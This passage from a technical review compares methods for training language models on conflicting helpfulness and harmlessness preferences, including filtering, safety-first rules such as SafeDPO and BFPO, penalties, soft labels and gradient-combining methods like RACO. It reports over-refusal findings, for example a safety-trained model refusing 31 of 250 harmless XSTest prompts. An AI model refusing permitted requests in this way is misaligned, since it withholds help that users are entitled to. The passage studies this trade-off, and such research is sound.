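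Discarding conflicting pairs also reduces steerability, as it did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, likewise found that DPO models trained only on non-conflicting pairs miss large portions of the Pareto front.

Filtering also does not avoid the choice between the attributes. Without the A–B pair, the data contains no direct comparison between a useful but risky answer and a safe but useless one, so the model's behaviour depends on the reference model and on side effects from other pairs. A cautious reference model will probably stay cautious, and one like Alpaca-7B may keep giving harmful answers.

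The gap is largest for prompts where helpfulness and safety actually conflict. The filter deletes the serial killer pair, for example. The surviving pairs on dangerous requests would mostly be ones where the safer response is also more helpful, such as the advice to see a lawyer in the bribery example. Few would show a plain refusal beating detailed instructions, which is one of the main things safety training is supposed to teach. The filter also doesn't distinguish these real conflicts from annotation errors.

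Preference divergence adds a further risk when safety is one of several attributes, because it gives them all the same weight. Zhang and colleagues list this equal weighting as something to improve. If the safe response in a pair wins on harmlessness but loses on helpfulness, detail and style, the three losses outweigh the win, so $d$ is positive and the pair goes to the bottom of the list.

Trainers can check whether filtering has depleted some types of prompt by counting the surviving pairs for each type. This is easy in PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels harm categories. If the filter removes most pairs on violent crime, say, but few on everything else, the trainer could keep the violent crime pairs and label them by an explicit rule, or replace them with new pairs in which one response wins on every attribute.

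## How do safety-first rules settle conflicts, and what do they cost?

A safety-first rule keeps the serial killer pair and makes the refusal the chosen response. If filtering deletes the pair instead, the model never trains on an example of a refusal beating detailed instructions. The safety-first rule is lexicographic, meaning it compares the yes-or-no safety labels first and considers helpfulness only when they are the same, just as alphabetical order considers second letters only when the first letters match.

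| Safety labels | Chosen response |
|---|---|
| Both safe | The more helpful one |
| One safe, one unsafe | The safe one |
| Both unsafe | Depends on the version of the rule |

A yes-or-no safety label produces many ties, which helpfulness can then break. If the rule instead put the harmlessness ranking first, and every pair had a clear harmlessness winner, helpfulness would never decide a preference, and the result would be the same as training on harmlessness alone.

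### What if both responses are unsafe?

The simplest safety-first rule is DPO-safe-first, a baseline that Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) built for comparison with their own method in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. If both responses are safe, it picks the more helpful one. Otherwise, it picks the less harmful one, even if both are unsafe.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Its ideal model never writes an unsafe response, so ranking unsafe responses is unnecessary. It keeps the labels if the more helpful response is safe, and swaps them if only the less helpful response is safe.

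Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, place all responses on a single scale. Safe and helpful responses come first, then safe and unhelpful ones, then unsafe and unhelpful ones, and unsafe but helpful responses come last. Between two unsafe responses the less helpful one therefore wins, on the view that detailed harmful instructions are worse than vague ones. Their method, BFPO, turns the ranking into a number for each pair:

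$$g = 1.5\, s_{\text{more}} - 0.5\, s_{\text{less}} - 0.5$$

Here $s_{\text{more}}$ is 1 if the more helpful response is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $s_{\text{less}}$ is defined the same way for the less helpful response. The loss is proportional to $(z-g)^2$, with $z$ measured toward the more helpful response, so training moves $z$ to $g$ and stops there.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | DPO-safe-first | SafeDPO | BFPO's target for $z$ |
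|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | More helpful wins | More helpful wins | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | More helpful wins | More helpful wins | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Less harmful wins | Pair dropped | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Less helpful wins | Less helpful wins | −1 |

*Llama 2* dropped pairs from its safety data if annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, instead of reversing the label. It kept pairs in which they preferred the safe response, as well as pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

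The versions can disagree when both responses are unsafe. Suppose response A to the cleaning question and response D, which recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, both count as unsafe. DPO-safe-first picks A, SafeDPO drops the pair, and BFPO picks D because it is less helpful, on the assumption that the more helpful of two unsafe responses does more harm. That assumption is reasonable for bomb instructions but fails for bad advice, which is often unhelpful because it is dangerous.

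### The bar for "safe" is a weight in disguise

A safety-first rule seems to spare the trainer from choosing attribute weights. But someone still has to decide what counts as safe. Response A scored 4 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and B scored 2 and 4:

| Lowest harmlessness score that counts as safe | Safe responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A and B | A wins on helpfulness |
| 4 | B only | B wins |
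| 5 | Neither | B wins under DPO-safe-first and BFPO; SafeDPO drops the pair |

Raising the safety threshold from 3 to 4 reverses the preference between the two responses, just as lowering the helpfulness weight below one third did. A trainer can see the weight and change it easily, but the threshold is usually written into the annotators' guidelines, so changing it means labelling the data again.

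The bar also creates an odd trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the bar is 3 and scores are written as (helpfulness, harmlessness). A response with scores of (4, 3) beats one with (3, 5) because both meet the bar, so the two extra points of harmlessness don't count. But a response with scores of (1, 3) beats one with (5, 2) because only the first meets the bar, so a single point of harmlessness outweighs any amount of helpfulness. A weighted sum would give each point of harmlessness the same weight at every level.

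When a safety-first rule sets a minimum harmlessness score, a label error near that minimum can reverse a preference. Suppose one response deserves 5 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, another deserves 1 and 3, and an annotator mistakenly gives the first a 2 for harmlessness. Under a weighted sum, with 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, the first response still wins by 2.9 to 2.4. Under a rule that requires a harmlessness score of at least 3, it loses because the mistaken score falls below the minimum.

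The noise model from earlier put the error rate for safety labels at about 10%. When the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, wrongly labeling the unsafe response safe makes it the chosen one. Either both responses look safe and helpfulness decides, or the unsafe response looks like the only safe one. So about one in ten of these pairs would teach the model the opposite of what the rule intends. In pairs of two safe responses, about 9% would flip because the annotator wrongly labeled only the more helpful one unsafe.

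Automatic labels can be much worse. Ji and colleagues tested several safety classifiers on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the first version of Meta's Llama Guard caught only 59% of the unsafe responses. If its mistakes were spread evenly, a trainer who relied on it would choose the unsafe response in about 41% of the pairs where that response was the more helpful one. Their own classifier told safe from unsafe responses correctly 93% of the time. But its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was only 0.49 for minor harm, where the threshold for calling a response unsafe matters most, compared with 0.81 for moderate harm.

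### When does a large penalty give the same result?

A trainer could also subtract a fixed penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BSO* that any penalty larger than the largest possible helpfulness gap puts every safe response above every unsafe one. With helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, the gap is at most 4, so a penalty of 4.1 gives the same winner as a penalty of a million. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a response leads by about 2.9 if 95% of annotators find it more helpful, and by about 4.6 if 99% do.

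The one exception is when both responses are unsafe. The penalties then cancel, and the more helpful response wins however large $C$ is. A plain penalty would therefore favour the more helpful of two sets of bomb instructions. Nguyen and colleagues drop these pairs as well, but for a different reason. Their ideal safe model almost never writes either response, so they see nothing useful to learn from their order.

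Getting the order right in each pair is easier than getting a model to stop writing unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be for the ideal model to write them at most a share $\epsilon$ of the time:

$$C \geq (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

Here $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ is the range of the helpfulness reward, and $\delta$ is the smallest share of safe responses that the reference model gives to any prompt. Suppose the range is 4, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\delta$ is 1%. A penalty of about 5.2 would keep unsafe responses below one in a thousand. Raising $\beta$ to 1, which penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily, would raise the required penalty to about 15.5. If the reference model never answered a prompt safely, no finite penalty would be enough.

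In practice, adding the penalty to the DPO loss doesn't work on its own. When the more helpful response is the only unsafe one, the loss for the pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(z + C)$$

with $z$ still measured toward the more helpful response. The slope is $\sigma(z+C)-1$, which is never positive. At $z=0$ it is −0.5 without a penalty and about −0.007 with a penalty of 5. So the penalty nearly silences the pair, but what little push remains is still toward the unsafe response. The direction would reverse only if the dataset also contained the opposite helpfulness label for the same pair, from annotators who disagreed. Most datasets have one label per pair.

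SafeDPO and BSO therefore swap the labels, then use the penalty as a margin. With $z$ now measured toward the safe response, SafeDPO's loss for a swapped pair is $-\log\sigma(z-\Delta)$. At $\Delta = 10$, the value in its main experiments, the gradient with respect to $z$ stays almost at its maximum size until $z$ gets close to 10, while for an ordinary DPO pair it is already close to zero by $z=3$.

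It is unclear how much the margin matters. Kim and colleagues found that the share of harmless answers was high at every margin from 0 to 20, and that helpfulness fell at 50. Nguyen and colleagues tried penalties from 5 to 50 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with a different loss. Small penalties barely improved safety, 30 worked best, and from 40 upward the model became too cautious without becoming safer. Very large values made the model worse in both studies, but the results conflict on whether a trainer who has already swapped the labels needs a margin at all.

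### How well do the rules work?

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K by imitation, then trained it on about 27,000 pairs from the same dataset. They scored answers to the test prompts with the Peking University group's reward and cost models. Helpfulness is 0 for the model before preference training and 10 for the model trained with DPO on the helpfulness labels.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
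|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 10.00 | 38.6% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 9.04 | 50.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 1.04 | 76.8% |
| SafeDPO | 4.86 | 97.2% |

The second and fourth rows give the most informative comparison. Both methods drop pairs with two unsafe responses and keep pairs whose more helpful response is safe, but SafeDPO swaps the conflicting pairs while the filter deletes them. The margin explains little of the gap, since adding the same margin of 10 to the filtered data raised the harmless share only to 62.1%. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the pairs that a filter would delete, which is strong evidence against discarding them when safety is the goal.

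DPO-safe-first did much less well. Liang and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o rated their answers from 1 to 10:

| Model | Safe-first: helpful | Safe-first: harmless | Safe RLHF: helpful | Safe RLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.34 | 6.37 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.60 | 6.53 | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.90 | 6.31 | 3.40 | 8.47 |

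On average, the cost model scored DPO-safe-first answers as slightly unsafe for all three models. One likely reason is that DPO-safe-first keeps pairs in which both responses are unsafe, which train the model to write an unsafe answer because the alternative was worse. GPT-4o-mini labeled both responses unsafe in about 82% of the pairs in one PKU-SafeRLHF sample. DPO on the harmlessness labels also keeps these pairs and also fell well short of SafeDPO. But the two studies used different models and data releases, and nobody seems to have compared DPO-safe-first with and without these pairs.

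For BFPO, Zhang, Torr and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which they treated as safe, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured helpfulness by the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and harmlessness by the share of harmless answers to prompts that ask for harmful content.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% |
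| DPO, both datasets mixed | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO, both datasets mixed | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24% |
| BFPO, no constant and no balanced sampling | 15.59 | 88.76% |

In the mixed runs, the preferred response was the safer one in the safety data and the more helpful one in UltraFeedback. BFPO performs far better than mixed DPO, but probably not mainly because of its ranking. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss like BFPO's, achieved most of the same improvement without any ranking. BFPO's lead over IPO in harmlessness also disappeared when Zhang, Torr and colleagues removed the constant 0.5 from the formula and stopped drawing equal numbers of examples from each dataset, although BFPO stayed ahead on helpfulness.

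The ranking did better in a smaller experiment, which gave Zephyr, a model that already had preference training, further training on 1,500 harmful prompts it had answered harmfully. BFPO raised the share of harmless answers from 62.94% to 88.79%, compared with 74.39% for DPO and 72.82% for IPO, and helpfulness rose as well.

SACPO, a stepwise method from 2024, has no rule for individual pairs. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, SACPO trains the model first for helpfulness and then for safety. By the DPO formula, an ideal first stage multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its helpfulness reward. A second stage with a safety reward $g$ and its own constant $\beta'$ multiplies it by $e^{g/\beta'}$. The final model is therefore the same as one trained on the weighted sum $r/\beta + g/\beta'$, so a large enough lead on helpfulness can still outweigh safety, even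 though safety is trained last.

### Do safety-first models refuse too much?

The clearest evidence comes from XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. Kim and colleagues counted full and partial refusals of the harmless prompts as over-refusal, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Training | Over-refusal | Harmless answers to harmful prompts |
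|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| P-SACPO (a variant of SACPO) | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, while the other safety-trained models refused between 3 and 10. It gave no harmful answers, but the others gave them to about one in six harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the rule's strictness, because the ideal model gives unsafe responses zero probability and may also avoid anything that looks similar.

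Liang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method, and GPT-4o estimated how much it refused 817 ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models trained with the safety-first rules, DPO-safe-first and BFPO, averaged 0.067 and 0.065, about a third of the 0.212 for Safe RLHF, which uses an adjustable penalty.

The results are less contradictory than they look, partly because XSTest's questions were written to sound dangerous and most of TruthfulQA's don't. More importantly, the model that refused more was also the safer one in both comparisons. Over-refusal seems to depend on how far training pushed the model toward safety, which the rule only partly determines. A fairer test would compare methods at the same level of safety, for instance by training Safe RLHF with a stricter limit until it matched SafeDPO's 100% and then counting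 refusals.

The training data probably contributes to the loss of helpfulness too. Safety-first rules let helpfulness decide only when both responses are safe, which is rare in data built from harmful requests. Such data contains many winning refusals and few good answers to harmless questions. In BFPO's experiments, DPO on the safety data alone scored 4.34 on AlpacaEval, compared with 10.99 for DPO on helpfulness data. Adding ordinary prompts with two safe responses seems like the obvious remedy, and it would not change how the rule treats dangerous requests.

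On harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, human annotators rated 49.9% of SafeDPO's answers helpful, compared with 86.8% for the model before preference training. The annotators were told to ignore safety, so much of the drop comes from the model refusing requests it should refuse.

### Should a small risk outrank a large benefit?

The best argument for safety-first rules is that no amount of helpfulness should make up for some harms. Suppose detailed murder instructions score 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 1 and 4. The instructions have the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.5. A trainer could fix this case by giving harmlessness more weight, but would have to check that no other pair still favors the unsafe response. A safety-first rule prefers the safe response however helpful the unsafe one is.

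The rule is also easy to audit. Anyone can work out which response should have won from the two yes-or-no safety labels and the helpfulness preference, and a search for pairs with an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one should return nothing. A weighted sum is much harder to check, because the auditor has to judge whether a weight such as 0.3 was right.

The main argument against the rule is this same rigidity. With a bar of 4, response A loses because its warning about acids comes late, even though B is a blanket warning that doesn't help with limescale. A slightly risky answer to a medical question would also lose to "see a doctor", however much good the information might do. The rule also treats all unsafe responses alike. SafeDPO drops a pair of unsafe responses even if one involves minor harm and the other describes an attack on a power grid, although the comparison might be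 worth learning.

A safety-first rule can take the severity of harm into account. Ji and colleagues argue that safety isn't binary and that different levels of harm call for different responses, though they use their levels to build a classifier, not to label pairs. A trainer could make the penalty depend on the level, for example 1 for minor harm, 3 for moderate and 10 for severe. If A's late warning counts as minor harm, A wins by 3 to 2. If it counts as moderate, B wins by 2 to 1. Because a penalty of 10 is larger than any possible gap on a five-point scale, a severely harmful response always loses to a safe one, but a response with minor harm can still win if its score is high enough. The scheme's weak point is labelling, because classifiers are worst at recognising minor harm.

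### Limiting the average harm instead

*Safe RLHF*, with its adjustable penalty, offers another reply, which is to limit the average harm of the model's answers instead of ruling on each one. Its algorithm maximises

$$\text{average helpfulness} - \lambda \times \text{average cost}$$

and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the average cost within the limit (a cost above zero means unsafe). Over three rounds, with new prompts from people trying to provoke the model, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

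A limit on the average cost is weaker than a rule for each response. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which passes a limit of zero although one answer in ten is very harmful. Safety-first rules are meant to prevent this kind of trade. Kim and colleagues suggest that limiting only the average explains why Safe RLHF refused fewer harmless prompts on XSTest but still answered some harmful ones.

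*Safe RLHF* needs reinforcement learning, but its idea can also be applied to fixed data. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) combines DPO with a safety constraint and reports higher rewards than a Safe RLHF approach under the same constraint. The method scores each response as its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, relabels the pairs by that score, and adjusts $\lambda$ to meet a limit on harm that the trainer sets. For the cleaning question, suppose the cost is 3.5 minus the harmlessness score, so A's cost is 0.5 and B's is −0.5. A's combined score is then $4 - 0.5\lambda$ and B's is $2 + 0.5\lambda$, so the label flips from A to B when $\lambda$ passes 2, which is equivalent to a helpfulness weight of one third.

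The choice of multiplier strongly affects the results. Kim and colleagues ran PeCAN, a related offline method, with several multipliers on the same data as SafeDPO. Raising the multiplier from 0.15 to 3.2 increased the share of harmless answers from 48.4% to 90.6% but cut helpfulness from 5.35 to 0.61. SafeDPO scored 97.2% and 4.86, which beat the higher setting on both measures and came close to the lower one on helpfulness. Kim and colleagues also developed SafeDPO, and their comparison used the cost model's judgments on harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure over-refusal, SafeDPO's main weakness.

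## Can conflicting pairs be kept and weighted, or split by attribute?

A trainer can keep both labels of a conflicting pair in the loss instead of deleting the pair or choosing one winner. According to the one-pair calculation, a weight of $w$ on helpfulness then makes training settle where $\sigma(z) = w$. Several methods that keep the data use this same loss in different notation. Others change how far training goes or the path it takes.

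### Soft labels

A soft label replaces "A is better" with a probability that A is better. One method sets this probability from the attribute weights, so a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness gives A a label of 0.8. Another passes the gap between the weighted sums through the Bradley-Terry formula, which at equal weights gives A 0.62, as in the Nemotron-4 example. The first method would give 0.5 at equal weights, because it ignores that A's lead on helpfulness is larger than B's lead on harmlessness.

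Conservative DPO uses the label $p$ to mix the losses for the two possible orders. This is the weighted loss from the one-pair calculation with $p$ in place of $w$, so training stops at $\sigma(z) = p$.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss. It replaces the chosen response's probability with a blend of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(A)^p\,\pi(B)^{1-p}$, and the rejected response's probability with the reverse blend. After cancellation, the loss is

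$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)z\big)$$

A label of 1 gives ordinary DPO. A label of 0.5 makes the loss constant, so the pair has no effect. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes $z$ toward A when the label is 0.8, which ordinary DPO treats as 1.

| Current $z$ | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.09 |

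Both soft-label losses depend on $p$, the probability that response A is preferred to B, and $z$, the scaled change in the log ratio of A to B since training began. At $z = 0$, both raise $z$ at the same rate, $p - 0.5$. When $p = 0.8$, conservative DPO stops at $z = 1.39$ and lowers $z$ if other pairs carry it further, while geometric DPO keeps raising it. On an evenly split pair, conservative DPO holds A and B at their original ratio, and geometric DPO ignores the pair, as a filter would.

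The argument for geometric DPO is that a model trained with conservative DPO can model preferences accurately and still write poor text. Suppose the reference model writes B ten times as often as A, and 80% of annotators prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, conservative DPO multiplies the odds of A by 4, so B is still 2.5 times as likely as A, and a model that always picks the most likely response still writes B. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the same label multiplies the odds by about a million, so the argument is much weaker at the values of $\beta$ people often use.

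The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on several datasets, including the two halves of HH-RLHF. To get soft labels, the researchers asked a larger model, PaLM 2-L, which response was better and used the probabilities it gave to the two options, averaged over both orders of presenting the responses. Labels on the original pairs clustered between 0.95 and 1, so they paired each winning response with a new one from PaLM 2-L to get more labels in the middle. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat GPT-4's.

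| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 5.74% | 31.54% |
| DPO | 16.23% | 41.02% |
| Conservative DPO | 16.11% | 39.53% |
| Geometric DPO | 19.83% | 43.31% |

Geometric averaging also helped IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, raising its harmlessness win rate from 43.37% to 51.92%. On a dataset of everyday plans with many labels in the middle of the range, geometric DPO won 72.36% of comparisons, versus 66.20% for DPO and 35.66% for conservative DPO. PaLM 2-L also judged the comparisons and helped select the final version of each model, so the results partly measure how closely each method matches PaLM 2-L's preferences.

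These experiments also test uncertainty rather than conflict. The helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were separate, and each label was the judge's confidence about one attribute. A label of 0.5 can mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that one is much more helpful and the other much safer. Ignoring the pair makes sense in the first case, but in the second it leaves the model with no guidance on requests where the two attributes favor different responses.

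### One loss per attribute

A trainer can instead split the data by attribute, give each attribute its own DPO loss $L_i$, and minimise the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i L_i$. This works on data like HH-RLHF, where no pair has both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label. On pairs that have both labels, this method is the same as conservative DPO.

In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) point out that minimizing a fixed weighted sum of losses can miss balanced solutions. Suppose three models have helpfulness and harmlessness losses of (0.2, 1.0), (1.0, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.65). No model is better than another on both losses. But for any weights that sum to 1, at least one of the two lopsided models has a weighted loss of 0.6 or less, so the balanced model, at 0.65, never has the lowest.

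On a single conflicting pair, every compromise between the two losses is optimal for some weight, because the losses trace a convex curve as $z$ changes. If no weighting produces a balanced model, the cause must be the way shared parameters tie many pairs together.

The main practical drawback is that each weighting needs its own training run. Chen and colleagues used five weightings to draw each front. DPO soups avoid this by merging separately trained models. *HyperDPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, extends DPO to several attributes with a hypernetwork, a network that generates parameters for another network. Chen and colleagues group it with methods that take the attribute weights as an input, so one model can cover many trade-offs.

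### Mixing rankings of several responses

The λ-DPO method from Sun and colleagues applies the weighted loss to a whole list of responses. For each attribute, it divides 100% among the responses to a prompt, then mixes these targets using the attribute weights, written $\lambda$. Training moves the model's own shares toward the mixture. The model's share for response $y_i$ is

$$\frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y_i|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)\big)^\beta}{\sum_j \big(\pi_\theta(y_j|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)\big)^\beta}$$

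With two responses, this share is $\sigma(z)$, and all-or-nothing targets give the weighted DPO loss. With more responses, the conflict can become a smaller part of the target. For the cleaning question, suppose each target share is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$:

| Response | Helpfulness target | Harmlessness target | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 9% | 17% |
| B | 3% | 24% | 14% |
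| C | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A and B still rank differently under the two attributes, but C gets most of the weight under both. This depends on the dataset containing a response like C.

Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and averaged their accuracy over six general benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. λ-DPO beat DPO on all four models, with gains from 1.0 point on Qwen2-7B (60.52 to 61.49) to 4.8 points on Llama-3-8B (58.44 to 63.26). These benchmarks don't measure a trade-off between attributes, and most of the gain may not come from mixing them. On Llama-3.2-1B, DPO scored 43.69, while λ-DPO scored between 45.53 and 45.78 with all the weight on one attribute and 46.23 with equal weights. Roughly three quarters of the gain on this model therefore came without mixing attributes, probably because the model learned from four responses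 at once.

Sun and colleagues also say users can change $\lambda$ after training, but their equations provide no way to do this, because the model's input includes the prompt but not $\lambda$. The loss is linear in $\lambda$, so training with randomly drawn weights gives the same average update as training with the average weights.

Their learned scheduler, which favours weightings with better predicted benchmark scores, has the same limitation. The scheduler raised the average from 46.23 to 46.82. The ten weightings in their worked example average about 0.20 for helpfulness, 0.23 for honesty, 0.32 for instruction-following and 0.25 for the last attribute. On average, the scheduler would therefore train toward a fixed mix that leans slightly toward instruction-following. To change its trade-off on request, a model would need $\lambda$ as an input.

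### Changing the direction of each update

Other methods keep the attribute losses unchanged but combine their gradients differently. Suppose training can change a model in two ways, by making it favour A over B and by making its writing clearer. Helpfulness improves fastest in the direction (1, 0.5), and harmlessness in the direction (−1, 0.5). The attributes disagree about A and B but agree about clarity. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the weighted update is (0.6, 0.5), which improves helpfulness and worsens harmlessness.

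The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for an update that improves every attribute by taking the shortest weighted average of the attribute gradients, here (0, 0.5). Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) starts from the weighted update and adds a correction that favours the worst-off attribute. The correction's length is a fraction $c$ of the weighted update's length.

| Method | Update | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on harmlessness |
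|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.8 and 0.2) | (0.6, 0.5) | +0.85 | −0.35 |
| CAGrad with $c = 0.4$ | (0.32, 0.64) | +0.64 | 0 |
| MGDA | (0, 0.5) | +0.25 | +0.25 |

MGDA and CAGrad both get their advantage from the clarity direction. On the A–B pair alone, only the first direction exists, and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. MGDA then makes no update, and CAGrad at $c = 0.4$ moves in the same direction as the weighted sum but at 60% of the speed.

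### RACO

Chen and colleagues presented their method, RACO, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. At each step, it computes a gradient $g_i$ from each attribute's DPO loss and combines them using the user's weights, $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. It then finds shares $p_i$, which add up to 1, that minimise

$$G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|, \qquad G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$$

So far this is CAGrad with user weights. RACO then cuts each share down to the user's weight if it is larger, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$, and moves the model against the direction

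$$g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$$

Clipping is used because CAGrad protects whichever attribute is doing worst, which is often the one the user cares about least. Noisy gradients in a large model add to the problem. In a toy example from Chen and colleagues, every pair has opposed labels, and the user weights the two attributes at 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad gives the first attribute a weight of 0.69 in the correction, so the correction points partly against the user's weighted gradient (a cosine of −0.46). Clipping cuts that attribute's weight in the correction to 0.05 and raises the cosine to 0.98.

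| Method, after 100 steps | Loss on the 5% attribute | Loss on the 95% attribute | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Minimum, where $\sigma(z) = 0.95$ | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Clipping clearly helps CAGrad here, but the plain weighted sum does better than CAGrad with or without clipping and has almost reached the minimum. That makes sense, because when every pair conflicts, there is no shared improvement for a correction to find.

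The convergence theorem fits this picture. If the losses are smooth and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the weighted loss $L_w$, meaning its gradient is zero. The point is also Pareto-critical, so no small change improves every attribute at once. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most

$$\frac{2L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}$$

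where $\theta_0$ is the starting model. The bound is lowest at $c = 0$, which is the plain weighted sum. It is about 1.2 times as high at $c = 0.4$ and 2.8 times as high at $c = 0.8$. The theorem therefore guarantees that the correction won't lead training away from the user's weights, but not that it will help. A second theorem shows that clipping gives a better one-step guarantee with two attributes, but the comparison is with unclipped CAGrad. Both proofs also use exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

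A language model's loss can have many critical points, so RACO could still settle at a better one, but only experiments can show whether it does. On the Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues found that RACO gave the best trade-offs between quality and brevity on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the quality of the Llama model's summaries, but only RACO also improved their brevity. Clipping mattered most when the weights were lopsided and made little difference when they were near 0.5.

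The safety experiments used BeaverTails data and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, but not Llama. GPT-5.1 compared the models' answers and was told to put harmlessness first. The table shows RACO's win rates against the weighted sum and against AMoPO, an offline method that adjusts the mix of attribute losses during training. The number in each heading is the weight on helpfulness.

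| Model | Weighted sum, 0.2 | Weighted sum, 0.5 | Weighted sum, 0.8 | AMoPO, 0.2 | AMoPO, 0.5 | AMoPO, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.86% | 50.60% | 53.01% | 78.92% | 59.03% | 66.27% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.83% | 64.46% | 53.61% | 43.37% | 49.39% | 54.21% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | 47.59% | 48.80% | 54.82% | 45.78% | 47.00% | 63.86% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | 57.83% | 59.04% | 70.48% | 66.27% | 71.08% | 76.51% |

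RACO won more than half of the comparisons in 18 of the 24 cells. All 24 percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. If that is the sample size, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and only three of the twelve results against the weighted sum are clearly above 50%. Those twelve results average 57%, which suggests a real but modest advantage.

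Chen and colleagues say RACO's results were weaker at high harmlessness weights because its answers were slightly less harmless but much more helpful, a trade-off that a judge that puts harmlessness first would not reward. They also chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the weighted sum has no such setting.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas and colleagues start from MGDA, which has a problem with scale. Because it looks for the shortest average, it puts most of the weight on attributes with small gradients, including those that have almost finished training. Rescaling every gradient to the same length fixes this but treats a finished attribute as just as urgent as one that has barely started. MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its loss instead, and finds the weights $c_i$ that minimise

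$$\left\|\sum_i c_i\,\frac{g_i}{L_i}\right\|$$

where the $c_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. It then applies these weights to the original gradients. An attribute with a large loss and a small gradient gets more weight, because it probably has further to go.

On a toy problem with two parameters, MGDA-Decoupled reached the solution in 265 steps, compared with 319 for the equal-length version and 1,201 for an equally weighted sum. But the two losses are lowest at the same point, so the example shows faster training rather than a better compromise.

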